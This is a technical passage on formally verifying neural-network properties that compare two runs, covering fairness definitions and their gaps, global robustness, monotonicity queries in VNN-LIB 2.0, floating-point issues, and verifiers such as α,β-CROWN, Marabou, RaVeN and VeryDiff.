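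The COMPAS network has three classes, and the method only approximates its confidence. When Athavale and colleagues ran the network on a counterexample, its true confidence was 0.969. We therefore know that the network is unfair with respect to ethnicity at confidence thresholds below 0.969 and fair at 0.999. We don't know whether it is fair between these values, even though the table lists a counterexample at 0.99.

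The proof at 0.999 guarantees that if the network assigns a defendant to a risk class with more than 99.9% confidence, changing only the defendant's ethnicity would not change that class. This confidence requires the winning logit to exceed each of the others by more than ln 999 ≈ 6.9.

The guarantee's value depends on how many defendants it covers. The network is right 74% of the time, so if its confidence matched its accuracy, its average confidence would also be 74%, and probably few defendants would be above 99.9%. If the network were overconfident, the guarantee would cover more defendants, but only because their confidence scores were inflated.

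The proof also excludes the people who most need it, because a sensitive attribute can most easily change the decision when the other evidence is evenly balanced, and the network's confidence is usually low in those cases. If a court uses the network's answer for every defendant, a guarantee with a confidence threshold of 0.999 is a weak protection against discrimination.

The definition also has a gap when there are several sensitive attributes, because it compares only people who differ in all of them. Suppose gender and ethnicity are each coded 0 or 1, and a network approves only applicants whose two codes match. The network passes because changing both codes leaves the decision unchanged, even though changing either one alone reverses it. This doesn't affect the experiments in the table, which vary one attribute at a time. But a developer checking several sensitive attributes should compare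 people who differ in at least one of them.

### Withheld attributes and proxies

Withholding the sensitive attribute from the network is enough to satisfy dependency fairness, because all the copies then receive the same input and must return the same class. Boetius and Leue consider the criterion overly simplistic for this reason and use it mainly as an example for experiments.

Withholding an attribute from a network doesn't remove the information that other inputs carry about it. Suppose all of a lender's applicants live in one of two postcodes, with 90% of group A in the first and 90% of group B in the second. If the lender's network approves everyone from the first postcode and no one from the second, it approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B. It still satisfies dependency fairness, because group isn't one of its inputs. Urban and colleagues give the examples of ZIP codes as a proxy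 for race and first names as a proxy for gender.

They reply that the user can declare a proxy sensitive as well. The verifier would then report that the postcode changes the decision. This works if people know the proxy and are willing to stop using it. But a network can also infer a group from several attributes that are each only weakly predictive, and declaring all of them sensitive could leave the network with nothing to base a decision on.

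Sometimes the dependence is intended. Urban and colleagues checked whether the number of prior offences affected the predicted risk for white defendants. In the median network trained on their race-balanced data, it did in about 18% of the input space for that group. They regard this as intended, since more prior offences should mean a higher risk. People have to decide whether a dependence measured with Libra is acceptable.

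### Choosing who counts as similar

Most of the ethical judgment lies in deciding which individuals count as similar. A verifier takes that definition as an input and does not check it, so a proof establishes fairness only to the extent that the definition is fair.

Urban and colleagues mention a commercial algorithm in US health care that rated Black patients as healthier than other equally sick patients because it used health costs to represent health needs. A verifier may certify this algorithm if an engineer defines similar patients as those with the same costs, but the algorithm fails if similar patients are defined as those who are equally sick.

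One response is to use a causal model, which describes how the sensitive attribute affects a person's other attributes. If discrimination by employers lowers the incomes of group 3 by 0.1 in the three-group example, the generator can take the income u that a person would have without this discrimination and return (1, u), (2, u) and (3, u − 0.1).

A network that ignores the group and approves everyone with an income of at least 0.5 now fails. At u = 0.55, it approves the applicant in groups 1 and 2 but rejects the same applicant in group 3, where their income is only 0.45. The test can therefore fail a network that does not take the sensitive attribute as input. To pass, the network would have to approve applicants in group 3 with an income of at least 0.4. But it would then violate dependency fairness, because an income of 0.45 would be enough in group 3 and too low in the other groups.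 A verifier cannot determine which of these requirements is right.

The causal version also depends on its equations being correct. People may dispute whether the gap is 0.1, or whether employers cause it, and data alone often can't settle such questions. The causal fairness that Urban and colleagues verify doesn't use equations like these, despite its name. A causal model may guide the choice of sensitive inputs, but the test changes only those inputs and ignores their effects on other attributes.

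Another response is to learn the distance from people's judgements about which pairs of cases deserve the same treatment. The learned distance can be included in the satisfaction function if it is a linear formula or a small ReLU network. However, it may reproduce the prejudices of the people who made the judgements. It can also be wrong for kinds of people they never compared, much as an autoencoder can be wrong about unusual digits.

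Even with a learned distance, requiring the same class for everyone within a fixed distance would bring back the decision-boundary problem. The inequality of Dwork and colleagues avoids this problem because it lets the probability of approval change gradually from one applicant to the next. But if the lender approves everyone whose probability is above 50%, two almost identical applicants can still get opposite decisions.

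### Fairness between groups

Group criteria compare the outcomes of whole groups instead of individuals. Demographic parity, for example, requires the same approval rate in each group:

P(approval | group A) = P(approval | group B).

Biswas and Rajan describe group fairness as an average-case requirement and individual fairness as a worst-case one. A network can satisfy either without the other. Suppose incomes in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a network approves only members of group A with incomes above 0.5 and members of group B with incomes of 0.5 or below. Both groups have a 50% approval rate, so demographic parity holds, but any two people with the same income from different groups get opposite decisions.

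Now suppose the network approves everyone with an income above 0.5, whatever their group. It satisfies dependency fairness, and with the same incomes as before it also satisfies demographic parity. But if the incomes in group B are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, the network approves only 37.5% of that group, compared with 50% of group A. The network hasn't changed, so we can't tell whether it satisfies demographic parity without knowing the distribution of incomes.

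For the same reason, demographic parity isn't a k-safety property for any k. If an auditor has seen the network's answers for 2,000 applicants, another network could give those same answers and still have equal approval rates. This is possible because, when incomes vary continuously, any 2,000 exact incomes together have probability 0. A verifier therefore has to bound the probabilities, as it does for the 80% requirement on approval rates.

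## Running the check with existing verifiers

In the worked example, any two network inputs within 0.1 of each other must give outputs within ε = 0.15 of each other. By the reduction theorem, this holds if the composed network M(x, t) is never negative for x in [−1, 1] and t in [−0.1, 0.1].

M isn't a plain stack of layers, so the verifier must accept general computational graphs, in which an operation can use the results of any earlier operations.

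### Linear bounds on a graph

α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which supports such graphs. Instead of an interval, it finds one linear function that lies below each value and another that lies above it. Affine operations are already linear. If the input z of a ReLU can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the line u(z − l)/(u − l) is an upper bound, and az is a lower bound for any slope a between 0 and 1.

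The library then works backwards from the output, replacing each operation with its linear bound. If a value feeds several later operations, the library adds up the coefficients from each. The result is a linear function of the numbers in the box, and its minimum is easy to compute.

In the example network, the upper bounds on the two ReLUs are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their sum is 1, so the output is at most 1, whereas intervals without a split gave an upper bound of 2.

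M is harder to bound. Its true minimum on the whole box is ε − 0.1, but linear bounds with well-chosen slopes show only that M is at least ε − 1, and intervals gave ε − 4. If the verifier is restricted to x between 0.1 and 0.9, neither copy has an undecided ReLU, so y = x and y′ = x + t. The x terms then cancel in y′ − y, leaving t, so linear bounds show that M is at least ε − 0.1 = 0.05. Intervals still give ε − 1.8 on this piece because they bound y and y′ separately.

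Near 0 and near the ends of the domain, the verifier has to split on ReLUs as well. For example, one case has 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.1 and x + t ≤ 0. Here y′ − y = −2x − t, which could be as low as −0.3 if we looked only at the ranges of x and t. α,β-CROWN also uses the condition that defines the case. Since x + t is not positive, adding it can only lower the expression:

−2x − t ≥ −2x − t + (x + t) = −x ≥ −0.1.

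Cutting the domain at 0, ±0.1 and ±0.9 gives six pieces, four of which need one more split. M is at least 0.05 in all ten resulting cases, so the requirement holds.

According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN extends this on larger networks by adjusting the slopes a with gradient ascent to tighten the bounds and by adding further linear constraints called cutting planes. On smaller networks, it uses mixed-integer programming.

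### Verifiers that accept such graphs

α,β-CROWN was the only verifier that Boetius and Leue named in 2023 as already supporting general graphs, and support is still uneven. In the 2026 competition, Bright handled only fully connected and convolutional networks, and nnenum had just added some support for residual connections, which carry a value past several layers. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, builds on auto_LiRPA. It searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds, first without and then with optimised slopes. It never splits the problem into cases.

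A tool can also accept several networks in one query, instead of a single graph that merges them. According to their developers, six of the 13 tools entered the two competition benchmarks that require this: α,β-CROWN, CORA, n2v, PyRAT, SuperSimple and Vibecheck. Vibecheck came second in the competition overall.

### The first attempt with two copies

In 2017, Katz and colleagues encoded global robustness using two copies of a network. Their solver, Reluplex, searched for two inputs within δ of each other for which some class's scores differ by at least ε. If no such pair exists, the network is globally robust.

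Reluplex saves work by postponing the ReLUs. It first solves the linear part of the problem and derives bounds on the variables. These bounds often show that a ReLU is always active or always inactive, so the solver never has to split on it.

This works well when the input box is small. Both ReLUs of the example network have a known phase around x = 0.8 with δ = 0.1, but neither does on the whole domain, and the second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs with unknown phase. Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

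Even local checks could be slow. Proving that no score changes by 0.03 or more near one input to a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs took 10.6 hours sequentially and 2.5 hours on five machines. For global checks, Katz and colleagues suggested dividing the domain among many machines and starting where the output changes most steeply, since the search can stop at the first violation.

### Confidence in a solver without softmax

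Athavale and colleagues returned to the two-copy approach in 2024 with Marabou. They wanted to verify the asymmetric confidence-based definition, under which no input within δ of a confident input may have a different class. Marabou supports linear constraints, ReLUs, maxima and absolute values, but not softmax, which contains exponentials.

They first rewrote softmax using the sigmoid function, Sig(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The probability of class i is exactly

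pᵢ = Sig(zᵢ − L), where L = ln(sum of exp(zⱼ) over all other classes j).

L is at least the largest other logit, which we can call z_other, and exceeds it by at most ln(m − 1), where m is the number of classes. This gives bounds that need only a maximum and a sigmoid:

Sig(zᵢ − z_other − ln(m − 1)) ≤ pᵢ ≤ Sig(zᵢ − z_other).

The paper has a plus sign before the logarithm, but the proof in its appendix requires the minus sign. With three equal logits, every probability is 1/3. The formula above gives a lower bound of 1/3, while the paper's version gives 2/3.

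The sigmoid is still curved, so they replaced it with 35 straight segments that are never off by more than 0.005. Marabou has no "if" for choosing the right segment, but maxima and minima can do the same job. The sigmoid is convex below 0 and concave above 0. In a simplified version with four segments q₁ to q₄, the approximation is

min(max(0, q₁, q₂), 0.5) + max(min(1, q₃, q₄), 0.5) − 0.5.

For a negative input, the second term is 0.5 and cancels the final −0.5, so only the first term matters. For a positive input, the first term is 0.5 instead. (The paper swaps the 0.5 and the 1 in the second term, which would make that term always 1.)

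Marabou also can't return the index of the largest output, so the method runs one query per class. The query for class i searches for a pair of inputs within δ of each other such that the first copy of the network predicts class i with confidence above τ and the second copy predicts a different class. If no query finds such a pair, the property holds for the approximated network.

### Why more classes weaken the result

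Let η be the largest error of the straight-line sigmoid. For the winning class, Athavale and colleagues prove that the true probability exceeds the approximate one by at most

(m − 2)/(√(m − 1) + 1)² + 2η.

The first term is the largest possible gap between the two sigmoid bounds. If a = exp(z_other − zᵢ), the upper bound is 1/(1 + a) and the lower bound is 1/(1 + (m − 1)a). For the winning class, a is between 0 and 1, and the gap is largest at a = 1/√(m − 1).

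To certify a network at threshold τ, the engineer must run the queries at τ minus this error. The theorem also requires the approximate confidence to stay above 0.5, so there is a lowest certifiable threshold for each number of classes. The table leaves out 2η, which adds 0.01 when η = 0.005.

| Classes | Main error term | Lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
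| 10 | 0.5 | 1 |

The theorem can't certify anything for a digit classifier with ten classes, because it would require a confidence above 1, which is impossible. Athavale and colleagues limit the method to classifiers with two to five classes.

A finer calculation would recover some of this loss. If an input's true confidence is above 0.99, then a is below about 0.01, and with ten classes the lower sigmoid bound is above 0.91. An engineer could therefore certify τ = 0.99 by running the queries at 0.9. Under the general theorem, the queries would have to run at 0.48, which is below the theorem's limit.

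As described, the implementation doesn't quite match the theorem. It subtracts the largest other logit and applies the sigmoid but omits the ln(m − 1) term, so it overestimates the confidence when there are more than two classes. A proof therefore also holds for the true confidence, apart from the sigmoid error, but a counterexample may be a false alarm. The paper interprets its results for the three-class COMPAS network this way, including the fairness proof at 0.999. If the implementation underestimated the confidence, as the theorem assumes, that proof would cover only confidences above 1.17, and confidence can't exceed 1.

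### Robustness of four small networks

Athavale and colleagues trained networks with up to 50 neurons on four tabular datasets. One of these, the Law School dataset, describes about 27,000 students, and the network trained on it predicts who will pass the bar exam. The fairness tests did not use this dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy | Robustness result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 | 71% | Counterexamples below τ = 0.7, proofs above 0.75 |
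| Adult | 2 | 77% | Proved above 0.5 |
| Law School | 2 | 94% | Proved above 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 3 | 74% | Proved above 0.5 |

The proofs for Adult, Law School and COMPAS took at most 50 seconds each on one processor. For German Credit, a 45-second binary search found that the lowest threshold that works is 0.75, to the nearest 0.05. This is a clear advance by 2017 standards, although the networks are still tiny.

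However, the proofs may reveal little about how robust useful classifiers are. With two classes, almost every input has a confidence above 0.5, so a proof at that threshold is close to a proof of the same-class requirement, under which continuous inputs cannot change the predicted class. The Adult network may be nearly constant. About 76% of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a classifier that always predicted this would be almost as accurate.

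For German Credit, the paper states that the network is robust at all input distances once the confidence threshold reaches 0.75. The counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network predicts both classes, so if any input had a confidence above 0.75, we could pair it with an input of the other class, however far away, and get a violation. Either no input reaches that confidence and the proof is vacuous, or the result holds only up to some distance. The paper tests distances only up to 1.0.

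### VNN-LIB 1.0

An engineer who wants to try several verifiers needs file formats they all accept. The competition uses ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for specifications. VNN-LIB 1.0 is a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard language of general logic solvers. A VNN-LIB 1.0 specification describes the counterexample the verifier should look for, so the engineer has to negate the requirement by hand.

Version 1.0 assumes one network with one input and one output. To compare two runs, engineers have to merge two copies of the network into a single ONNX file, with the drawbacks described earlier.

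Competition benchmarks use similar workarounds for other requirements. LinearizeNN compares an aircraft-taxiing controller with a linear approximation, so the permitted outputs depend on the input. Because the format couldn't express this dependence, the benchmark adds a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer that computes the comparison, which is part of what a satisfaction function does.

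VNN-LIB files also get long. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives a local robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The format also lacked an official grammar, so tool developers implemented slightly different versions of it.

### A monotonicity query in VNN-LIB 2.0

Version 2.0, which Roy and colleagues set out in 2026, lets a query declare several networks. Suppose a house-price model takes floor area and age, both scaled to [0, 1], and the price must not fall as floor area rises. After a first line with the version number, the query is:

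```
(declare-network price
  (declare-input X1 real [2])
  (declare-output Y1 real [1]))

(declare-network price_copy
  (equal-to price)
  (declare-input X2 real [2])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X1[0] 0.0) (<= X1[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X1[1] 0.0) (<= X1[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X2[0] 0.0) (<= X2[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X2[1] 0.0) (<= X2[1] 1.0)))

(assert (<= X1[0] X2[0]))
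(assert (== X1[1] X2[1]))
(assert (> Y1[0] Y2[0]))
```

Indices start at 0, so X1[0] is the first house's floor area and X1[1] is its age. The last three lines describe a violation, in which the second house is at least as large as the first, the two houses have the same age, and the first is more expensive. If no pair of houses meets all the conditions, the query is unsatisfiable and the model is monotone in floor area. Leaving out the line with the ages would repeat the mistake in the published monotonicity encoding.

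The query doesn't need an input generator or a satisfaction function, though a tool may build something similar internally. The engineer supplies the ONNX file separately when calling the verifier, so the same query works for the next version of the model.

The line with "equal-to" requires both declarations to use the same model file. The solver can then reuse the bounds it computes for one copy when it analyzes the other. A related keyword, "isomorphic-to", marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect that sharing bounds will make solvers much more efficient, but they report no measurements.

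Queries can also refer to values inside a network. The community has proposed letting them refer to derivatives too. Engineers could then state monotonicity as a condition on the slope, which requires one run of the network instead of two.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The 2025 round still used version 1.0. Kaulen and colleagues report eight teams and 25 benchmarks, divided into a regular and an extended track. In 2026, all 24 regular benchmarks came in both versions, and four of the six extended ones existed only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues write that the tools handled most of the version 2.0 files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained constructs they didn't support. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

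Requirements that involve several runs are still a small part of the competition. The monotonicity and isomorphic-network benchmarks supplied 100 of the 3,618 problems, with about 100 seconds for each. Tools that support only one network can still adopt the new format, because it includes a standard way to report what they can't handle.

### Languages above the query format

A query like the one above is easy to get wrong because the engineer has to negate the requirement, scale the inputs and keep track of the indices. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two languages that leave more of this work to a compiler.

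CAISAR builds on WhyML, an existing language for verifying programs. An engineer can define a condition once and reuse it, refer to several networks, and load a dataset by name instead of copying its values into the specification. CAISAR translates the specification into VNN-LIB and can pass it to many verifiers.

**Vehicle** lets the engineer write "for all" directly. Its type system checks the sizes of inputs and outputs before verification starts. The engineer can also state the requirement in ordinary units, such as square metres, and specify how to convert them into the network's inputs. This matters because a correct proof about scaled numbers can describe the wrong houses if the scaling is wrong.

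Vehicle can also pass a proved property to Agda, a proof assistant, where an engineer can use it in a proof about the larger system. It can turn the same specification into a training objective that pushes the network towards meeting the requirement. However, Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

### Real numbers and rounded arithmetic

The word "real" in the query lets the solver treat the model as a function on real numbers. Writing "float32" instead makes the query about 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is closer to what the deployed model uses. Roy and colleagues included the "real" type because many existing solvers ignore rounding, and they wanted whoever writes a query to accept that risk explicitly.

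Choosing "float32" doesn't fully determine the computation either. In floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and ONNX files don't record the order of additions. Cordeiro and colleagues add that the software may use different algorithms on different machines, and that parallel execution can change the result from one run to the next.

This is a particular problem for requirements that compare runs, because the theory assumes that each input produces exactly one output. If the deployed house-price model returned 300,000.01 euros for a house and 300,000.00 for the same house a moment later, it would violate monotonicity even though the floor area had not changed. A requirement that allows a small drop, such as one euro, is easier to guarantee in practice.

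Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another found an acceptable counterexample to it. Since 2026, the inputs have had to meet the specification exactly, so the two ages in the query above would have to be identical. If the outputs miss their conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the result as evidence against a tool that proved the property.

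Some tools address parts of the problem. According to its developers, PyRAT accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU. Marabou can produce a proof certificate that a separate, simpler program checks, which protects against bugs in the verifier but not against differences between the verified model and the deployed one. Developers can also convert a network to integer arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't matter, but mainstream verifiers don't handle such networks, so verifying them requires different solvers. Verifiers for ordinary software could in principle analyse the deployed code itself, but they don't scale well to the size of neural networks.

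## Bounding the difference between two runs

Proving the worked example with linear bounds on a product network took ten cases, although the original network has only two ReLUs. Most of that effort went into recovering a fact known from the start, that the two inputs are at most 0.1 apart. Verifiers designed for pairs of runs preserve this information by bounding the difference between the runs at every layer.

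### How a product network loses the connection

When a verifier bounds each copy of the example network separately, intervals put both outputs in [0, 2], so the verifier can only show that they differ by at most 2. It would get the same bound even if the inputs had to be within a millionth of each other, because the calculation doesn't use the distance between them. Tighter bounds on each copy don't solve this, since even the exact output range, [0, 1], allows a difference of 1, ten times the true maximum.

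The verifier can instead track the difference between the two runs directly. An affine layer maps the values z and z′ to Wz + b and Wz′ + b, which differ by W(z − z′). The bias b cancels, so the layer introduces no error. In the example network, the inputs of the first ReLU differ by d = x − x′ and those of the second by −d, and both differences lie in [−0.1, 0.1]. A ReLU never increases the size of a difference, so the outputs of each ReLU also differ by at most 0.1. Adding the two output intervals gives [−0.2, 0.2].

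This is much better than 2, but still twice the true maximum of 0.1. Multiplying the layer norms, which gave K = 2 for this network, produces the same bound. Intervals for the difference don't capture that the two ReLUs pull in opposite directions, so their differences can't both be 0.1.

### Relational neurons

To do better, the verifier needs a formula that relates the difference after a ReLU to the difference before it. Fukuda and colleagues define a relational neuron as a variable for the difference between one neuron's values in two runs. Let d be this difference before the ReLU and r the difference after. As in LipSDP, r always lies between 0 and d, but its exact value depends on the two inputs to the ReLU. For example, inputs of 0.3 and 0.2 give d = 0.1 and r = 0.1. Inputs of −0.2 and −0.3 also give d = 0.1, but r = 0.

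On a graph of r against d, the possible points form two triangles that meet at the origin. A linear solver can't handle this shape directly, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If d ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u) and the lower line from (l, l) to (u, 0):

l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ r ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

With l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, the first ReLU of the example network satisfies

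d/2 − 0.05 ≤ r₁ ≤ d/2 + 0.05.

The second ReLU receives −d, so

−d/2 − 0.05 ≤ r₂ ≤ −d/2 + 0.05.

Adding the two removes d and leaves −0.1 ≤ r₁ + r₂ ≤ 0.1, which is the exact answer for the whole domain and requires no splitting.

This method works less well on most networks. The lines allow r = 0.05 even when d = 0, although identical inputs always give identical outputs, and this slack builds up over many layers. Tracking only the difference also ignores the actual values in each run. The steep ramp from the discussion of Lipschitz bounds, ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 0.1), always stays in [0, 0.1]. But when two inputs are 0.1 apart, each ReLU's input differs by 100 between the runs, and the lines then allow the outputs to differ by 100.

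A verifier therefore has to bound the individual runs as well. Their bounds often show whether a ReLU is active or inactive, and this can determine the difference exactly:

| ReLU in the first run | ReLU in the second run | Difference between the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 |
| Active | Active | The difference between the inputs |
| Active | Inactive | The first input |
| Inactive | Active | Minus the second input |
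| Undecided | Inactive | The first output |
| Inactive | Undecided | Minus the second output |
| Undecided | Active | The difference between the inputs, plus a correction for the undecided ReLU |
| Active | Undecided | The same, with the correction subtracted |
| Undecided | Undecided | Anything between the two lines |

### The interleaving twin-network encoding

The two lines come from *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022), which is about finding the smallest ε for which a network satisfies the bounded-output-change definition at a given δ. A mixed-integer program can find this value exactly by encoding two copies of the network, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

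In the basic encoding, constraints connect the two copies only at the inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues add two variables for every hidden neuron, one for the difference before the ReLU and one for the difference after it. The values in the second run then follow from those in the first run and the differences. If the solver treats every ReLU exactly, the extra variables don't change the answer. They become useful when the solver takes shortcuts, and the method takes two:

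- **Decomposition.** The method works through the network a few layers at a time. For each neuron, it computes a range for the value in one run and a range for the difference between the runs, and passes both on to later layers.
- **Relaxation.** Linear constraints replace the ReLUs. The method uses the usual triangle for the first run and the two lines for the difference. It keeps the exact ReLU for a limited number of neurons where the linear constraints are loosest.

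The paper illustrates the benefit on a network with two inputs in [−1, 1], three ReLUs and δ = 0.1. The outputs can differ by at most 0.2. Decomposition with the basic encoding gives a bound of 1.5, because the distance between the runs is lost after the first layer. With the interleaving encoding, decomposition gives 0.3 and relaxation gives 0.275.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method on networks that predict cars' fuel consumption, with δ = 0.001, and on digit classifiers, with δ = 2/255. The exact methods could not solve the larger networks within a day, so for those the table gives the largest change that an attack algorithm found near images or cars in the dataset. The true maximum lies between that change and the method's upper bound. The table shows one of the digit classifiers' ten outputs.

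| Network | Hidden neurons | True maximum change | Certified bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel consumption | 8 | 0.0583 | 0.0657 | 0.3 seconds |
| Fuel consumption | 32 | 0.0481 | 0.0673 | 5 seconds |
| Fuel consumption | 64 | At least 0.0452 | 0.0731 | 50 seconds |
| Digits | 1,416 | At least 0.347 | 0.578 | 4.8 hours |
| Digits | 5,824 | At least 0.519 | 1.521 | 3.5 hours |

(The neuron counts are those listed with the results. The paper's text gives higher ones for the digit classifiers.)

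With 32 neurons, the mixed-integer program took 74 seconds and Reluplex did not finish in 24 hours. With 64 neurons, neither finished. The new method handled networks almost a hundred times larger, and its bounds cover the whole input domain, but they are loose. On the small networks, the certified bound is 13% to 40% above the true value, and on the largest network it is almost three times the value the attack achieved.

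Whether a bound of 1.521 is useful depends on the classifier's scores. The paper also reports a bound of 1.175 for another output of the same network. The gap between these two digits' scores can therefore shrink by at most about 2.7 when every pixel changes by up to 2/255. If the original gap is larger than that, the lower-scoring digit can't end up scoring higher than the other.

Wang and colleagues also used a certified bound in a safety argument for a simulated car that follows another car. A network estimates the distance to the car in front from a small camera image, and a controller sets the acceleration. A separate analysis showed that the car stays safe if the distance estimate is never off by more than 0.14. The verifier proved that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's own error was at most 0.0730, so the total error is at most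 0.1298, which is within the limit.

The bound of 0.0568 is proved for every image in a box of permitted pixel values, but 0.0730 is only the largest error on the images in the dataset, so the conclusion that the car is safe depends on that sample. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacks that changed pixels by up to 2/255, the error never exceeded 0.14. With attacks of up to 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

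### RaVeN

The twin encoding requires solving several optimisation problems for every neuron, so it takes hours on a digit classifier. RaVeN, a 2024 verifier that Fukuda and colleagues describe, instead passes linear formulas from layer to layer, much as bound propagation does for a single run.

RaVeN starts with a difference of at most δ in each input. At an affine layer, it multiplies the difference by the weights. At a ReLU, it uses the bounds on the two individual runs to choose the matching row of the table of ReLU states. It also uses the sign of the difference when known. For example, if the first run's value is at least the second's before the ReLU, it still is afterwards. If both ReLUs are undecided and the difference can have either sign, RaVeN uses the same two lines as Wang and colleagues. This collection of rules is called DiffPoly. It is an abstract domain, a family of shapes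 that a verifier uses to enclose all the values a network can produce.

Fukuda and colleagues ran RaVeN as a baseline for their own method, on 817 problems that use the bounded-output-change definition:

| Networks | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 |
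| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 |

RaVeN solved 115 problems, or 14%. It took about 3 seconds on average for collision avoidance and less than a minute for digits. It computes its bounds only once, so it can't tighten them if they are too loose. The 702 unsolved problems may include false requirements as well as true ones that RaVeN couldn't prove.

The neuron counts also make the image results look stronger than they are. Both inputs had to lie in a small box around one chosen image, with a radius between 2/256 and 12/256. Both can vary, as in global robustness, but the domain is about as small as in a local robustness check. Most ReLUs have a known state in such a box, so the problem is much easier than the whole-domain problem that Wang and colleagues solved.

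### Zonotopes

The third approach uses zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a constant plus fixed multiples of some unknown numbers, each of which can be anything between −1 and 1. In matrix form, it is the set of points

c + Ge, for every vector e with entries in [−1, 1].

The vector c is the centre, and the columns of G are called generators. For example, 0.5 + 0.5a covers the interval [0, 1] as the unknown a varies from -1 to 1.

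The advantage over intervals is that several values can share an unknown. If x = 0.5 + 0.5a, then 1 − x = 0.5 − 0.5a, and adding the two formulas gives exactly 1, whereas interval arithmetic would give [0, 2]. To find a formula's range, we add up the absolute values of its coefficients and move that far from the centre in each direction.

Affine layers turn zonotopes into zonotopes without error, and so do ReLUs with a known state. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the verifier replaces the output with a sloping band. It uses the slope λ = u/(u − l) and a new unknown f for the error:

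λz − λl/2 + (λl/2)f.

In the example network on [−1, 1], x is a, and both ReLUs have λ = 0.5. Their outputs are 0.5a + 0.25 + 0.25f and −0.5a + 0.25 + 0.25g. The signs of the error terms don't matter. The sum is 0.5 + 0.25f + 0.25g, which gives the exact range [0, 1].

But a second copy of the network introduces its own error unknowns. Subtracting one output from the other leaves four unrelated error terms of size 0.25, so the computed bound on the difference is [−1, 1], even if the two inputs are identical.

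Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, avoid this by computing a third zonotope for the difference alongside those for the two runs. Their tool, VeryDiff, compares two networks on the same input, such as a classifier before and after pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. The difference therefore starts at 0 and comes from the weights. If the two networks have weights W₁ and W₂ in some layer and the values z₁ and z₂ enter it, then

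W₁z₁ − W₂z₂ = W₁(z₁ − z₂) + (W₁ − W₂)z₂.

The first term carries the existing difference forward, and the second adds the difference this layer introduces. For two copies of the same network, the second term is 0.

Researchers had disagreed about whether ordinary verifiers need such help. An early paper on comparing networks found product networks inefficient because the errors of the two copies accumulate, and a 2024 paper challenged this view. Teuber and colleagues tested the question by running VeryDiff with and without the difference zonotope. On pruned digit networks where the outputs had to agree within a fixed amount, VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many queries with the zonotope as without it. It also proved more queries than α,β-CROWN (352 versus 175) but found fewer counterexamples (62 versus 110).

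### Encoding two nearby inputs

Athavale and colleagues built their tool TwoSafe on top of VeryDiff. Global robustness reverses VeryDiff's setting, because both runs use the same network on different inputs. The zonotopes at the input layer must therefore describe exactly the pairs of inputs within δ of each other, and several natural attempts fail. The following example uses one input in [0, 1], δ = 0.1, and unknowns a, b and c between −1 and 1.

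| Attempt | x | x′ | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same formula for both inputs | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.1b | Misses pairs |
| Unrelated inputs | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.5 + 0.5b | 0.5a − 0.5b | Allows a distance of 1 |
| Unrelated inputs and difference | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.5 + 0.5b | 0.1c | Loose bounds |
| Second input as a shifted copy | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.5 + 0.5a + 0.1b | −0.1b | Leaves the domain |
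| Shared and private parts | 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b | 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c | 0.05b − 0.05c | Exact |

Using the same formula for both inputs is unsound because it forces x and x′ to be equal. The verifier then never checks a pair such as (0, 0.1), even if the separate difference formula allows it.

If the verifier treats the two inputs as unrelated, it covers every close pair but also distant pairs such as (0, 1). It could add the distance condition back at the end, but by then the bounds inside the network would be very loose.

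Giving the difference its own unknown restores the limit of 0.1 but loses the difference's relation to x and x′. The tool often has to combine a difference with a value, for example when it computes the difference minus half of x. If the formulas for the difference and x are unrelated, the computed range is [−0.6, 0.1]. The encoding with shared and private parts gives the exact range, [−0.55, 0.05].

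A shifted copy lets x′ range from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier may report a counterexample outside the domain. Reducing the shared part from 0.5 to 0.4 would keep x′ in the domain, but x would then cover only [0.1, 0.9], which is again unsound.

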